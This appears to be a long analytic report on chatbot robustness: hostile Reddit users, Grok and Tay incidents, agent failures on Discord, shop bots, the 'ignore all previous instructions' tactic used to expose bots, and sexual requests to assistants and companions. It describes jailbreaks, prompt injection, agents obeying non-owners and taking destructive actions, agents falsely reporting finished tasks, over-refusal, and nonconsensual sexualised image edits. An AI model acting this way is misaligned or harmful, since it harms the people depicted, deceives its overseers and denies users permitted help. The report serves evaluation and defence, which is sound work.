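The researchers also found that toxicity in users' earlier comments predicted hostile conversations, but the paper exaggerates how strongly. It reports that moving from one standard deviation below the average toxicity to one above raises the predicted probability of hostility by 0.801, or about 80 percentage points. This appears to be a misreading of a rescaled coefficient. The ordinary coefficient in the same table is 0.321, so even moving from the lowest possible toxicity score to the highest would add only about 32 percentage points. The whole model explains less than 5% of the variation in hostility, so a forum operator could not use a member's past rudeness to predict with any confidence who will abuse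 the bot.

### One obscene taunt and one threat

The supplement contains the researchers' codebook but no complete transcripts. The codebook describes each label they used for the conversations and gives an example. Ten labels describe what people talked about, and five describe how a conversation turned out. None is specific to sexual requests or sexual bargaining.

One example is obscene and appears under "questionable content", a label for strong profanity, slurs and hate speech. The user tells the bot that he will answer its question if it performs a sex act on him. This is phrased as a sexual bargain, like the newcomer's offer on the gardening forum. But a chatbot can't perform the act, so he was probably just telling it to go away.

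The codebook's example of manipulation is a user who wants the bot to play a snail and threatens suicide if it won't make snail noises. He may well have been joking, but the message is still hard to answer because the threat could be serious, and making the noises wouldn't show whether he is safe. The paper doesn't print the bot's reply to this message or to the one about sexual bargaining. These are the only specific cases of their kind in the paper, and it doesn't estimate how common sexual bargaining was.

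### Did the bots really resist jailbreaks?

Foote and colleagues write that the bots handled attempts to troll or jailbreak them and showed resilience to bad faith. Readers can't check this because the paper does not report how many people tried, what they asked for or how often the bots complied. The 98 hostile conversations include jailbreak attempts, but it is unclear how many.

It is also unclear what would have counted as a failure. The bots had a task and a tone to keep to, but the first-wave prompts did not forbid anything in particular, and the second-wave prompt ruled out only a condescending or judgmental manner and a focus on specific comments. OpenAI's training would have made the models refuse some requests, but not a request for snail noises. If the bot had made the noises, one reader might call it a successful manipulation and another a harmless way to keep a conversation going.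 An attack success rate requires a written rule about such cases, preferably one the researchers set before reading the transcripts.

The people who judged the bots had also built them, which is normal in a study of persuasion. The two who developed the codebook compared their labels and discussed disagreements, but they published no agreement rate and had no outside judge. Partial compliance with a jailbreak is easier to overlook or excuse than an angry reply, so the claim that the bots resisted jailbreaks needed independent checking more than the claim that they stayed calm. Even if none of the 98 hostile conversations contained a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, and the limit would be higher for jailbreaks alone because there were fewer of them.

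The setting may also have helped the bots. The communities had active moderators, although none took part in the private chats. Each participant had recently had a comment removed, and the invitation came through the moderators' channel from an account with moderator access, so some may have worried about their standing in the community. They also knew that researchers would keep the conversation, which could have restrained them further. An attacker using a throwaway account on an open public forum has neither concern and may have spectators to impress.

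A recount could settle part of this. The researchers promise to release anonymised conversations and the code under open licences when the paper is published. The software is already on GitHub, but the January 2026 paper mentions the conversations only as a future release. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* explains that replacing usernames does not make people anonymous if their comments appear next to their conversations, because anyone can search Reddit for the text. It advises researchers to consider keeping conversations private or sharing them only with approved colleagues. The problem is probably worst for the first wave, which contains about four fifths of the hostile conversations, because the bot quoted each user's removed comment in its opening question.

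With access to the transcripts, two independent reviewers could mark every request a bot should have declined and record whether it complied. They would have only 457 conversations to read, most of them short. They could also label sexual bargaining separately and break down the results by model.

### Openly labelled bots on X and Discord

The nearest public comparison is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers on the social network X when a user tags its account. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of these threads, describes a recurring pattern in which people tried to provoke, mislead or disrupt Grok, apparently to perform rather than to learn anything. Grok rarely confronted them or gave a standard refusal. It usually replied in a neutral or playful way and steered towards a harmless subject. When one user wanted to see an AI go on a three-day drinking binge, Grok pointed out that AIs have no bodies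 and offered to analyse cocktail recipes.

This agrees with the Reddit result and extends it to users with an audience. It has the same weakness, though, because the pattern comes from reading examples, without a reported rate. The drinking prompt is also very mild. Whether a lack of refusals is good depends on what people asked for. Deflecting a silly request with a joke is sensible, but a bot that seldom refuses may also be answering requests it should decline.

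Provocation is only part of what people do with Grok. *Asking Grok* (2026) sorted users' prompts by purpose and found that 36.6% asked for information and 17.8% asked Grok to check whether a claim was true. Most users prompted it only once, and those who came back were more likely to use it for debate. A request to check a false claim would count as verification whether Grok corrected the claim or repeated it. The study gives operators an idea of the ordinary traffic a public bot receives, which the Reddit experiment could not do because it invited only people who had posted a toxic comment.

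The results were very different in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents on Discord in a live laboratory environment, sometimes normally and sometimes as attackers. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts and access to files, and could run commands on a computer. The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive actions. In several cases, they reported that a task was finished when it wasn't.

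The two studies do not show that chatbots became less robust. The Discord testers were experts looking for faults, and the agents could do far more damage than the Reddit bots, whose models could only write messages. The Discord study also describes some attacks that failed, but its eleven cases were selected as notable failures. Neither those cases nor a general statement about resilience gives a success rate.

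Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot with the personality of a female student, became popular in early 2021 and then went offline for a long period after users got it to produce hate speech and other troubling answers. Choi and colleagues used 639 posts showing conversations with the bot, but users chose what to share, so the posts can't be used to measure how often such attempts succeeded.

| Study | Where people met the bot | Who took part | What the researchers recorded |
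|---|---|---|---|
| Foote and colleagues | Private messages on Reddit, 2023–24 | Unpaid volunteers with a recent toxic comment | Hostile and reflective conversations |
| *@GrokSet* | Public threads on X | Anyone who tagged Grok | A pattern of calm redirection, without a rate |
| *Asking Grok* | Public threads on X | Anyone who tagged Grok | The purpose of each prompt |
| *Agents of Chaos* | A laboratory setup that included Discord | Twenty AI researchers | Eleven selected failures and some failed attacks |
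| Choi and colleagues | A Korean chat service, 2021 | Users who posted their own screenshots | 639 posted conversations |

None of these studies reports the share of attacks that succeeded. The Discord study is the easiest to extend because the full log of the server's conversations is public, so anyone could count both the failed and the successful attempts.

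## How have chatbots been made to misbehave in public threads?

The best-known chatbot failures happened on Twitter (now X), where a bot replies publicly under its own name. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in March 2016, and xAI's Grok caused public scandals in July 2025, the following winter and again in August 2026. Users tricked the bots into some of the posts, as operators have often said, but other posts followed a mistake by the operator or an ordinary request that the bot should have declined.

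### How a tagged bot puts a reply together

Suppose a member of the gardening forum posts a photo of a yellowing tomato plant. Other members argue about the cause, and one tags the bot to ask who is right. The question makes no sense without the rest of the thread, so the software has to collect other people's posts.

| Step | On the gardening forum | Whose text enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call | A member tags the bot and asks who is right | That member's |
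| 2. Thread | The software fetches the opening post and the replies | Anyone who has posted there |
| 3. Profiles | It looks up the members, perhaps to see where they garden | Each account's owner |
| 4. Images and links | It reads the photo and any linked page | Whoever made them, including any words in the photo |
| 5. Search | It looks for tomato diseases on the forum or the web | Anyone who can publish online |
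| 6. Assembly | It adds the system prompt and passes everything to the model | The operator's |
| 7. Publication | It posts the reply under the bot's name, after any output filter | The bot's own |

All the text from the first five steps is untrusted. The bot's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the software may read it the next time somebody tags the bot, and one bad reply can lead to another.

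A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, posted what appears to be a copy of Grok's instructions. They list tools for analysing X profiles, posts, links and uploaded images, and for searching X and the web. The copy does not come from xAI, but the company's later statements confirm that Grok reads earlier posts in a thread and searches the internet.

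For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues sampled 41,735 exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025. In about half of them, the user had tagged Grok deep in a thread, where it may have to read many strangers' posts. Grok answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it. Half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the median opening post in these threads had 39,304. Most bad replies will therefore have very few readers unless somebody spreads a screenshot.

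### Tay repeats what users dictate

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated the casual style of a young American woman and was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Users soon found that it would repeat a sentence on request, and they dictated racist and sexist ones. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) notes that Tay also produced offensive posts that users had not dictated. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay denied it.

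Microsoft suspended the Twitter account of its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and more than 96,000 posts. A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised the next day and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but the company did not say what it was.

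This explanation fits the dictated posts well but the others less well, because a bot that learns from strangers can pick up hateful phrases without any coordination among them. Microsoft had expected some trouble and given Tay fixed, harmless answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, but a list of subjects cannot cover everything users might dictate.

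Microsoft deleted the offensive posts and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally reactivated the account during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one message several times a second, and Microsoft took it offline again. In December 2016, the company released a different chatbot, Zo, instead of a repaired Tay.

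### Grok follows the tone of a thread

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software that runs Grok on X. The next day, according to CBS News, Grok claimed that a person in a screenshot was celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It gave her a surname that is often Jewish and made an antisemitic remark about it. When several users asked what the remark meant, Grok answered with a stereotype about Jewish activists. Another user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler.

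Users pointed out that Grok had misidentified the person and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok admitted the mistake several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes later in the same conversation. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it. That evening, it stopped Grok from replying on X, although the television station KEYT reports that people could still use the bot in a private tab. On 9 July, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.

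Three days later, the company gave a more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes. The 7 July change had added a set of outdated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to find the cause of the fault, and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging.

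According to xAI's account, reprinted in Willison (2025), these lines together led Grok to put engaging the user above its other values in some cases, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread instead of refusing to join in. The fault was in the operator's text (step 6 in the table), which gave strangers' text (step 2) more influence over the reply.

xAI removed the outdated code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt. This explanation is more convincing than Musk's because it identifies a change that the company could test, although outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

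Grok's earlier posts still affected its answers after the repair. When users asked Grok 4, a version released that month, for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with that. This time the text entered through step 5. In response, xAI added an instruction, quoted by Willison, that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity and should avoid searching X or the web for such questions. The company later added that this applies even when a user asks Grok to search.

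xAI had already had trouble with its instructions twice that year. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to *xai blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, it promised constant monitoring, stricter control over who could edit the prompt and publication of the prompt on GitHub. In February, an engineer had told Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. The measures promised in May did not prevent the July failure. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders find faults only if the running system uses that text and nothing else.

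### Grok edits photographs on request

In May 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in underwear or bikinis. By late December, this had become a trend on X. A user would reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and describe the change in plain words, and Grok would publish the altered picture in the thread. Most of the targets were women and girls, and they had not agreed to the edits. Some users also asked for sexualised poses or for blood and bruises.

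Several groups tried to measure the scale:

- Journalists from Reuters watched requests to Grok for ten minutes on 2 January 2026 and counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis.
- An analysis covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January put the output at 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour.
- In a sample of 20,000 images from the last week of December, about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger.
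- *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a message board where people request sexual images of real people, cites an estimate of 3 million sexualised images made with Grok, 23,000 of them of children.

The ten-minute count covers requests for one kind of edit and the hourly figure covers finished images of several kinds, so dividing one by the other would not give an attack success rate. The figures also depend on judgements about what is sexualised and how old a person looks. Even so, they are far too high to be explained by a few skilled attackers.

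X put the responsibility on its users. A spokesperson said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok.

xAI introduced the repairs in stages. On 9 January, it limited Grok's image replies on X to paying subscribers, but other people could still use X's editing button or Grok's own website and app. On 14 January, it announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing, although verified users could still do so. Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) adds that xAI blocked the generation of images of people in revealing clothing in places where it is illegal, without naming them. In March, the company restricted the image generator on Grok's website and app to paying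 subscribers. People were still using Grok to make sexual images of real people in June.

In January, Indonesia blocked Grok for about three weeks, Malaysia for 12 days and the Philippines for about five days. Regulators or prosecutors in Britain, Ireland, France and California opened investigations.

These users did not need a jailbreak or persistence. The staged restrictions also show that xAI could control who made such images, so the failure concerned what the product allowed as much as how well the model resisted requests for them.

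### Grok repeats text from user profiles

In August 2026, users put inflammatory statements in their X profiles and asked Grok to repeat them word for word, which it did in public replies. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, the replies included a false accusation that Musk had viewed child sexual abuse material and a call for his assassination. Screenshots spread widely, although the posts soon disappeared and X banned some of the accounts.

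When users asked Grok what had happened, it said the cause was a "prompt-injection glitch". IBTimes UK found no formal statement from xAI or Musk and no announced change to the system, so the public has only the bot's explanation. That explanation is weak evidence because a chatbot generates an account of its own failure in the same way as any other answer, and it may have no access to the logs or code that would show the cause. In July 2025, Grok had said its praise of Hitler came from an earlier version of the model, but xAI later traced the praise to the bot's instructions.

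This was also probably not a prompt injection as defined earlier, because the reported profile texts were statements, not instructions. The instruction came from the user who asked Grok to repeat them, and Grok followed it. The incident resembles Tay's dictated posts, except that the words were in a profile instead of the user's message. Separating instructions from other text is one defence open to operators, but a system that did this perfectly could still have published the words. Preventing this kind of failure requires checking what the bot is about to say under its own name.

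### Did users manipulate Grok?

The four cases involve three causes: text that users planted for the bot to repeat, a fault in the operator's instructions or settings, and compliance with a request that needed no trick. An operator can tell them apart by asking what would have prevented the post. Tay's dictated posts and the profile posts would not exist without planted text. If xAI's account is right, keeping the earlier instructions would have prevented at least much of what Grok wrote in July 2025. The edited photographs came from compliance with plain requests, without planted text or a sudden fault.

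Musk's claim that users manipulated Grok has some support in the July case, but xAI's instructions had made the bot much easier to manipulate. One user did ask a leading question about the 20th century that invited an answer about Hitler, and xAI said that hateful posts in a thread led Grok to reply in the same vein. But the question contained no trick, and a bot with sound instructions should have been able to decline it. Engadget reports that some of the replies with Nazi references came without any prompting. The timing also points to the instructions, because the trouble began within a day of the software change, and nobody has shown that users became much more hostile that morning.

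*@GrokSet*, which covers March to early October 2025, found Grok generally robust against direct abuse. Users got past its safety filters without complex jailbreaks by giving it a character to play or a tone to copy, which made toxic content look like a matter of style. This resembles the fault xAI described, in which Grok copied the tone of the thread. The data include the days of that fault, so the pattern may not be typical of Grok under its normal instructions.

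Mei and colleagues, whose sample begins in August 2025, found that Grok showed little tendency to agree with users who were wrong. It often defended its answers in an argument and apologised when it recognised a mistake. This suggests that the eagerness to please that Musk described was not permanent, at least in disputes about facts. But the photo-editing trend took off only weeks after their sample ended, and a bot that holds its position in an argument can still comply with a harmful request for a picture.

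A news report may not give enough detail to show why a chatbot misbehaved. In March 2026, Sky News reported that X was investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to user prompts. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify the accompanying video. The phrase "in response to user prompts" could describe a leading question, a dictated slur or a plain request for a racist joke, and the operator would need a different fix for each.

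A wrong diagnosis can leave the fault in place. Banning the people who planted profile text removes their accounts, but other users can still plant it. If xAI had only banned the users who asked about Hitler, Grok would still have had the instructions that made it copy users' tone.

### Shop and restaurant bots

Companies also use chatbots on their websites to answer customers. These conversations are private, so the public usually learns about failures from screenshots, and some of the most popular screenshots are probably fake.

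In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's customer-service bot would debug computer code for free. According to Fast Company, an unnamed source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the company believed the images in the posts were fraudulent. The source speaks for the company, which has a reason to deny the story. Still, the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so the number of posts doesn't strengthen the claim. Grok's summary of trending news on X repeated the claim as fact and listed it as having 1.6 million views.

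An almost identical story about Chipotle's bot, Pepper, had spread in March. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokesperson, said that someone had Photoshopped the post and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot write code. Her denial is stronger than McDonald's because she made a technical claim that an outsider could check. If Pepper only selects from prepared answers, no prompt could have made it produce the program in the screenshot.

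The evidence about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, is better but uneven. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, researchers got it to list places to obtain dangerous chemicals and suggest ways for minors to buy alcohol. In one test, Rufus had just refused to help find an ordinary item of clothing, so the test showed over-refusal as well as a safety failure. The magazine also quotes Lasso Security, whose researchers found that Rufus would answer questions on almost any subject.

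A second set of claims comes from Reddit users, who said that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude, that only a simple keyword filter kept it to shopping, and that they could get around the filter to use the model for free. Fast Company presents the first claim as a discovery and attributes some of the rest to the users. The article includes no response from Amazon and no count of failed attempts, so it is evidence that Rufus sometimes left its task, but not of how often. Its description of the access as "unrestricted" is probably an overstatement, because the model's own training may still lead it to refuse some requests after the operator's restrictions fail.

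In late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told the dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to offer a $76,000 car for $1.

Air Canada's chatbot failed without any attack. It invented a discount policy, and a customer bought full-price tickets expecting a partial refund. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the company responsible for the information on its website. Because a tribunal examined the dispute, this case is better documented than the others. It also shows that a bot can harm its operator when answering an honest customer's question, a risk that testing only with attacks would miss.

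### What would authenticate a screenshot?

A screenshot alone is weak evidence of what a chatbot wrote, because anyone can edit the text of a web page before capturing it. For a public reply, the best evidence is the post itself, with its address, time and account. A researcher can request the post directly from the platform and compare its wording with the screenshot. A copy that an independent web archive made before the scandal spread is nearly as good.

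A missing post doesn't prove that a screenshot is fake. When Mei and colleagues tried to retrieve Grok's replies again after 48 hours, they recovered only 85%. For most of the missing replies they checked, the post that had prompted Grok was gone too. Operators also remove embarrassing replies, as Microsoft and xAI did. Investigators therefore have to save the evidence quickly, preferably before asking the operator about it.

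They also need everything the bot read. A cropped picture of one of Tay's replies might leave out the message that dictated it, and a picture of Grok's August 2026 posts might not show the profile that contained the words. Such a screenshot could be perfectly genuine and still mislead people about the cause. A complete record would include:

- the whole thread, with any images and links
- the text of the relevant profiles at that moment
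- the version of the bot and, if the operator will provide it, the system prompt

For a private chat, the operator's log is the strongest evidence. A company that denies an exploit could let an outside reviewer search its logs for the conversation by time and wording. That would have helped in the McDonald's case, where the public has to choose between a copied image and an anonymous denial. A link to the conversation on the operator's own site would also help, if the service offers one.

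Testers can also try to reproduce the failure. If several people independently get the same result and record the whole session, the bot can evidently fail in that way, even if the original picture was fake. If they cannot reproduce it, the failure may still have happened, because a model's answers vary and the operator may already have fixed the problem. An admission by the operator is also good evidence, since companies have little reason to confess to failures that never happened. xAI's apology in July 2025 confirmed that the posts were real, but it did not establish that the company's explanation was complete.

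### Telling a suspected bot to ignore its instructions

Some bots on social media pretend to be people. Users who suspect an account is one of them sometimes reply telling it to ignore its previous instructions and do something silly. If an account that has been posting about a war responds with a recipe, others in the thread can see that something is wrong.

Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, defend exposing automated accounts in this way as peaceful resistance to propaganda. They argue that a flood of automated posts creates a false impression of agreement, and that exposing one of the accounts weakens that impression without silencing anyone. Their main example, which they label unverified, is a widely shared screenshot in which an account with a Russian flag abandons its messages about Ukraine and gives a user a cupcake recipe. Their paper is a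 proposal and does not test how often the method works, which they leave to future research.

A genuine exposure of this kind is fairly good evidence that a language model wrote that reply. It does not prove that a model wrote the account's earlier posts, because a person may use software for only some of them, and it does not show who runs the account or whether a government pays for it. Day and colleagues mention two better sources for such questions. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had found five covert influence operations using its models, and an X feature showing where accounts are based revealed that several popular accounts about American politics operated from other countries. Both relied on information that ordinary users do not have.

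People can also play along as a joke, and bots can fail to respond. Suppose users challenge 100 suspicious accounts, of which 20 are bots. If half of the bots obey and two of the 80 humans supply a recipe for fun, 12 accounts look like bots and ten of them are. The other ten bots pass the test, along with 78 humans. If a better model resists the instruction and only one of the 20 bots obeys, three accounts supply a recipe, and two of them belong to people.

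These numbers are invented, but they show why the method becomes less reliable as models improve. Day and colleagues acknowledge that a bot that resists may seem authentic. They worry less about accusing a human, since they think this would probably cause only confusion. That may be too optimistic if users make such accusations often. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner in which people correctly identified language models only about 42% of the time in a simulated social network. If users' suspicions are that unreliable, many of the accounts they publicly challenge as bots will belong to real people.

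## How do chatbots respond to obscene requests and sexual bargaining?

The operator's rules determine whether a sexual reply counts as a failure, with two exceptions. Sexual content about minors, or about real people who have not consented to it, is harmful and counts as a failure under any policy.

### What operators permit

OpenAI has changed its position on sexual text several times. In May 2024, an example in its Model Spec had ChatGPT refuse to write an erotic story, though Michigan Public (2024) reports that the company was considering whether to allow such stories as creative expression. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI relaxed its guidelines to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, summarises an early version of those rules, in which the only content prohibited outright is sexual content involving minors. The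 model may not even rework such content when a user supplies the text.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults ask ChatGPT for erotica. The launch was delayed from December 2025 into 2026, then delayed again in March (Shrivastava, *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*). OpenAI later put the feature on indefinite hold to concentrate on business products (Thubron, *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*). In September 2026, the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

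This makes ChatGPT awkward to score. If it writes a love scene for a novelist, reviewers might disagree about whether the novel is an appropriate context or the scene is a failure. The bans on harmful content are much clearer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force since 29 October of that year, forbid "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". OpenAI's child safety page also forbids users to sexualise anyone under 18, groom minors or expose them to sexual content. The company seems stricter about pictures than about prose. In a letter on a US senator's website, it describes safeguards that should stop its products from generating any erotic or other adult images.

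xAI's terms for Grok are looser. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) quotes a passage warning that if users choose certain features or write suggestively, Grok may reply with coarse language or "sexual situations". This tells users what to expect, but it doesn't tell a tester which flirtatious replies are mistakes. xAI did set a firmer limit on sexualised pictures of real people in January 2026, after the scandal over edited photographs.

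Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the best known, Character.AI and Replika, have policies against abusive and sexual content. But Replika had an erotic role-play feature until its developers restricted it in early 2023, according to *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025). An erotic reply that was part of the product in 2022 could therefore count as a failure a year later.

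### Five possible responses and one scored exchange

When the newcomer on the gardening forum asks for dirty talk, the bot can respond in five ways. It can *refuse*, declining and saying nothing more; *deflect*, changing the subject without saying no; *set a boundary and continue*, declining and then returning to the task; *play along*, joining in the flirtation or joke without producing what he asked for; or *comply*.

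The table shows how an invented exchange scores under two policies. The gardening forum's strict policy forbids flirting and sexual talk, while a role-play app's permissive policy allows both between adults.

| What happens | Response | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer will describe his soil if the bot flirts first. It says no and asks about the soil again. | Sets a boundary and continues | Pass | Over-refusal |
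| He settles for a compliment on his looks. The bot gives him one as a joke. | Plays along | Failure | Pass |
| He points out that it is flirting already and asks for a short sexual story. It writes one. | Complies | Failure | Pass |
| He asks for another about a forum member, whom he names. It starts talking about compost. | Deflects | Pass | Pass |
| He mentions that he is 15. It ends the sexual talk. | Refuses | Pass | Pass |

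A reviewer applying the strict policy counts two failures in five replies. A reviewer applying the permissive policy counts no failures and one over-refusal until reading the last row, which shows that the story in the third row went to a minor. The bot couldn't have known this from the conversation, so an app that permits sexual text has to check ages before anyone starts chatting. Testing the model alone will not show whether the app does this. In January 2026, while still planning its adult mode, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors.

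Some operators would forgive the joke in the second row, but it matters because the newcomer uses it to argue for the story, as people usually do when haggling. A reviewer would have to read all three replies to see that the bot is less robust than the first suggests and how it got to the third.

### How voice assistants answered sexual harassment in 2018

In *#MeToo*, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser (2018) sent 35 harassing messages to a range of conversational systems and found that the systems did little to adapt their replies to the kind of harassment. They repeated the test with more messages in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) and asked people to judge the replies.

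For the second study, the researchers searched 600,000 conversations between American customers and a chatbot for abusive keywords. About 5% of the data contained abuse, most of it sexually explicit. They weren't allowed to quote the customers, so they condensed the abuse into 109 typical messages of four kinds: questions about the bot's gender or sexuality, sexual comments, sexual insults, and sexual requests or demands.

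In July and August 2018, they sent these messages to Alexa, Siri, Google Home and Cortana, to four chatbots with hand-written rules, and to four that learned from data or retrieved replies from it. They also sent them to five adult chatbots, as examples of how not to answer. Two annotators sorted the resulting 2,441 replies into 14 types. Then 472 crowd workers rated how appropriate the replies were. The researchers defined "appropriate" as "acceptable behaviour in a work environment". The table gives the average ratings, from 0 to 1, for ten of the twelve types that the workers rated.

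| Type of reply | After all messages | After sexual requests or demands |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 0.465 |
| No answer | 0.445 | 0.420 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 | 0.430 |
| Joke that doesn't invite more | 0.429 | 0.432 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 | 0.434 |
| Changing the subject | 0.414 | 0.432 |
| Playing along | 0.408 | 0.382 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.401 | 0.483 |
| Flirting | 0.344 | 0.345 |
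| Insulting the user back | 0.341 | 0.333 |

Raters liked polite refusals best overall and flirting and insults least. The differences among the other responses are small, and many are not statistically significant. After a sexual request, raters slightly preferred a vague answer, such as the bot saying it is new and still working things out. "Playing along" is broader here than in the five options above and covers any direct answer, including a plain yes when someone asks whether the bot is a woman. This probably explains why raters scored it higher after questions about gender (0.421) than after sexual requests (0.382).

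Among the 190 raters whose details the researchers could use, scores varied with age but hardly differed between men and women. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes 0.308, their lowest score for any type of reply, while those aged 25 to 34 gave them 0.445.

The assistants seldom gave the reply that people liked best, a polite refusal. Cortana gave one 17% of the time and Alexa 2%. The commercial assistants mostly played along, joked or claimed not to know. Alley, a chatbot for people learning English, scored highest and refused politely 31% of the time. One of the worst results came from a model that the researchers had trained on Reddit comments with all abusive messages removed. About 44% of its replies could be read as flirting. For example, when a user mentioned enjoying pornography, it asked to hear more. That reply contains no obscene words, so an output filter could easily miss it.

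These results are weaker evidence for polite refusal than they look. The raters judged what suits a workplace, which is close to applying a strict policy, so their ratings may have little bearing on an adult role-play app. To catch careless raters, the researchers excluded anyone who gave high marks to the adult bots' sexual replies more than 55% of the time. This would also have removed people who like flirtatious bots, so it probably lowered the score for flirting.

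The raters were also onlookers who weren't trying to get anything out of the bot, so their ratings can't show which reply makes a harasser stop. Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge this and planned to test their strategies on real users. They also point out that participants in Chin and Yi's (2019) experiment on avoidant, empathetic and counterattacking replies abused the bot because the researchers had told them to, so they had no reason to carry on or to give up.

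The 2018 systems also provide little evidence about bargaining. The researchers repeated their messages to see whether the replies changed, and each system gave only 1.3 different replies to the same message on average. An assistant that gives the same stock answer every time can't be persuaded by repeated requests, but it is also of little use for conversation.

### Companion bots in posted screenshots

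Language models can respond to the whole conversation, and companion apps train them to be agreeable. Chu and colleagues studied 39,554 screenshots of conversations that users had posted between January 2022 and December 2023 in Reddit communities for apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai. They used a model to transcribe the screenshots, with about 90% accuracy, and then used OpenAI's moderation classifier to score each message for sexual content, violence, harassment and self-harm.

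The researchers used GPT-4.1 to sort the bots' replies to high-scoring user messages into five groups, adapted from a scheme by Cercas Curry and Rieser. The bots played along or flirted after roughly 60% to 70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassing ones. They refused less than 10% of the time in these cases.

Two people checked a sample of 100 labels and agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 61.3% of them, so the percentages are rough. The group for playing along includes both bots that answer a crude remark with a wink and bots that take full part in a sexual scene. Many of these replies may not have broken any rule, because Replika still had its erotic role-play feature for about half of the period.

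A bigger problem is that people choose which conversations to post. For example, a bot might play along in 200 of 1,000 conversations in which a user makes a sexual request, and decline in the other 800. If users post one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second, Reddit receives 20 conversations where the bot played along and eight where it declined. A researcher who counts these posts will find that the bot played along 71% of the time, although the true figure is 20%.

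The numbers are made up, but users do have a reason to post the more outrageous conversations. When Chu and colleagues grouped the comments under posts with harmful replies, the largest theme was humour and entertainment. They accept that their screenshots over-represent extreme exchanges. Refusals can also be over-represented, because annoyed users may post them to complain after an app tightens its filters, as some communities did when companies restricted erotic content. Since the bias can run in either direction, subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the figure.

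Users also choose which part of a conversation to post. Half of the conversations in the study have five messages or fewer. A user might spend an hour pressing a bot that keeps refusing, then post only the exchange in which it complied, and the bot would appear to have complied at once.

Cropping also makes it hard to tell whether the user or the bot started the sexual content. The researchers write that users "overwhelmingly" initiate harmful dialogue, but their counts for sexual content don't support that claim. They recorded the turn at which each side first crossed the classifier's threshold. Users led 674 to 383 at the first turn, but the totals over the first four turns were almost equal, at 1,268 for users and 1,262 for bots. The first turn in a screenshot may also come from the middle of a conversation, so the users' lead there doesn't establish that they started it.

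### When the bot makes the advances

Some Replika users said they had never wanted sexual talk and the bot kept starting it. Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English reviews of the app from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the bot, and human readers rejected 240. The remaining 800 make up 2.3% of the negative reviews.

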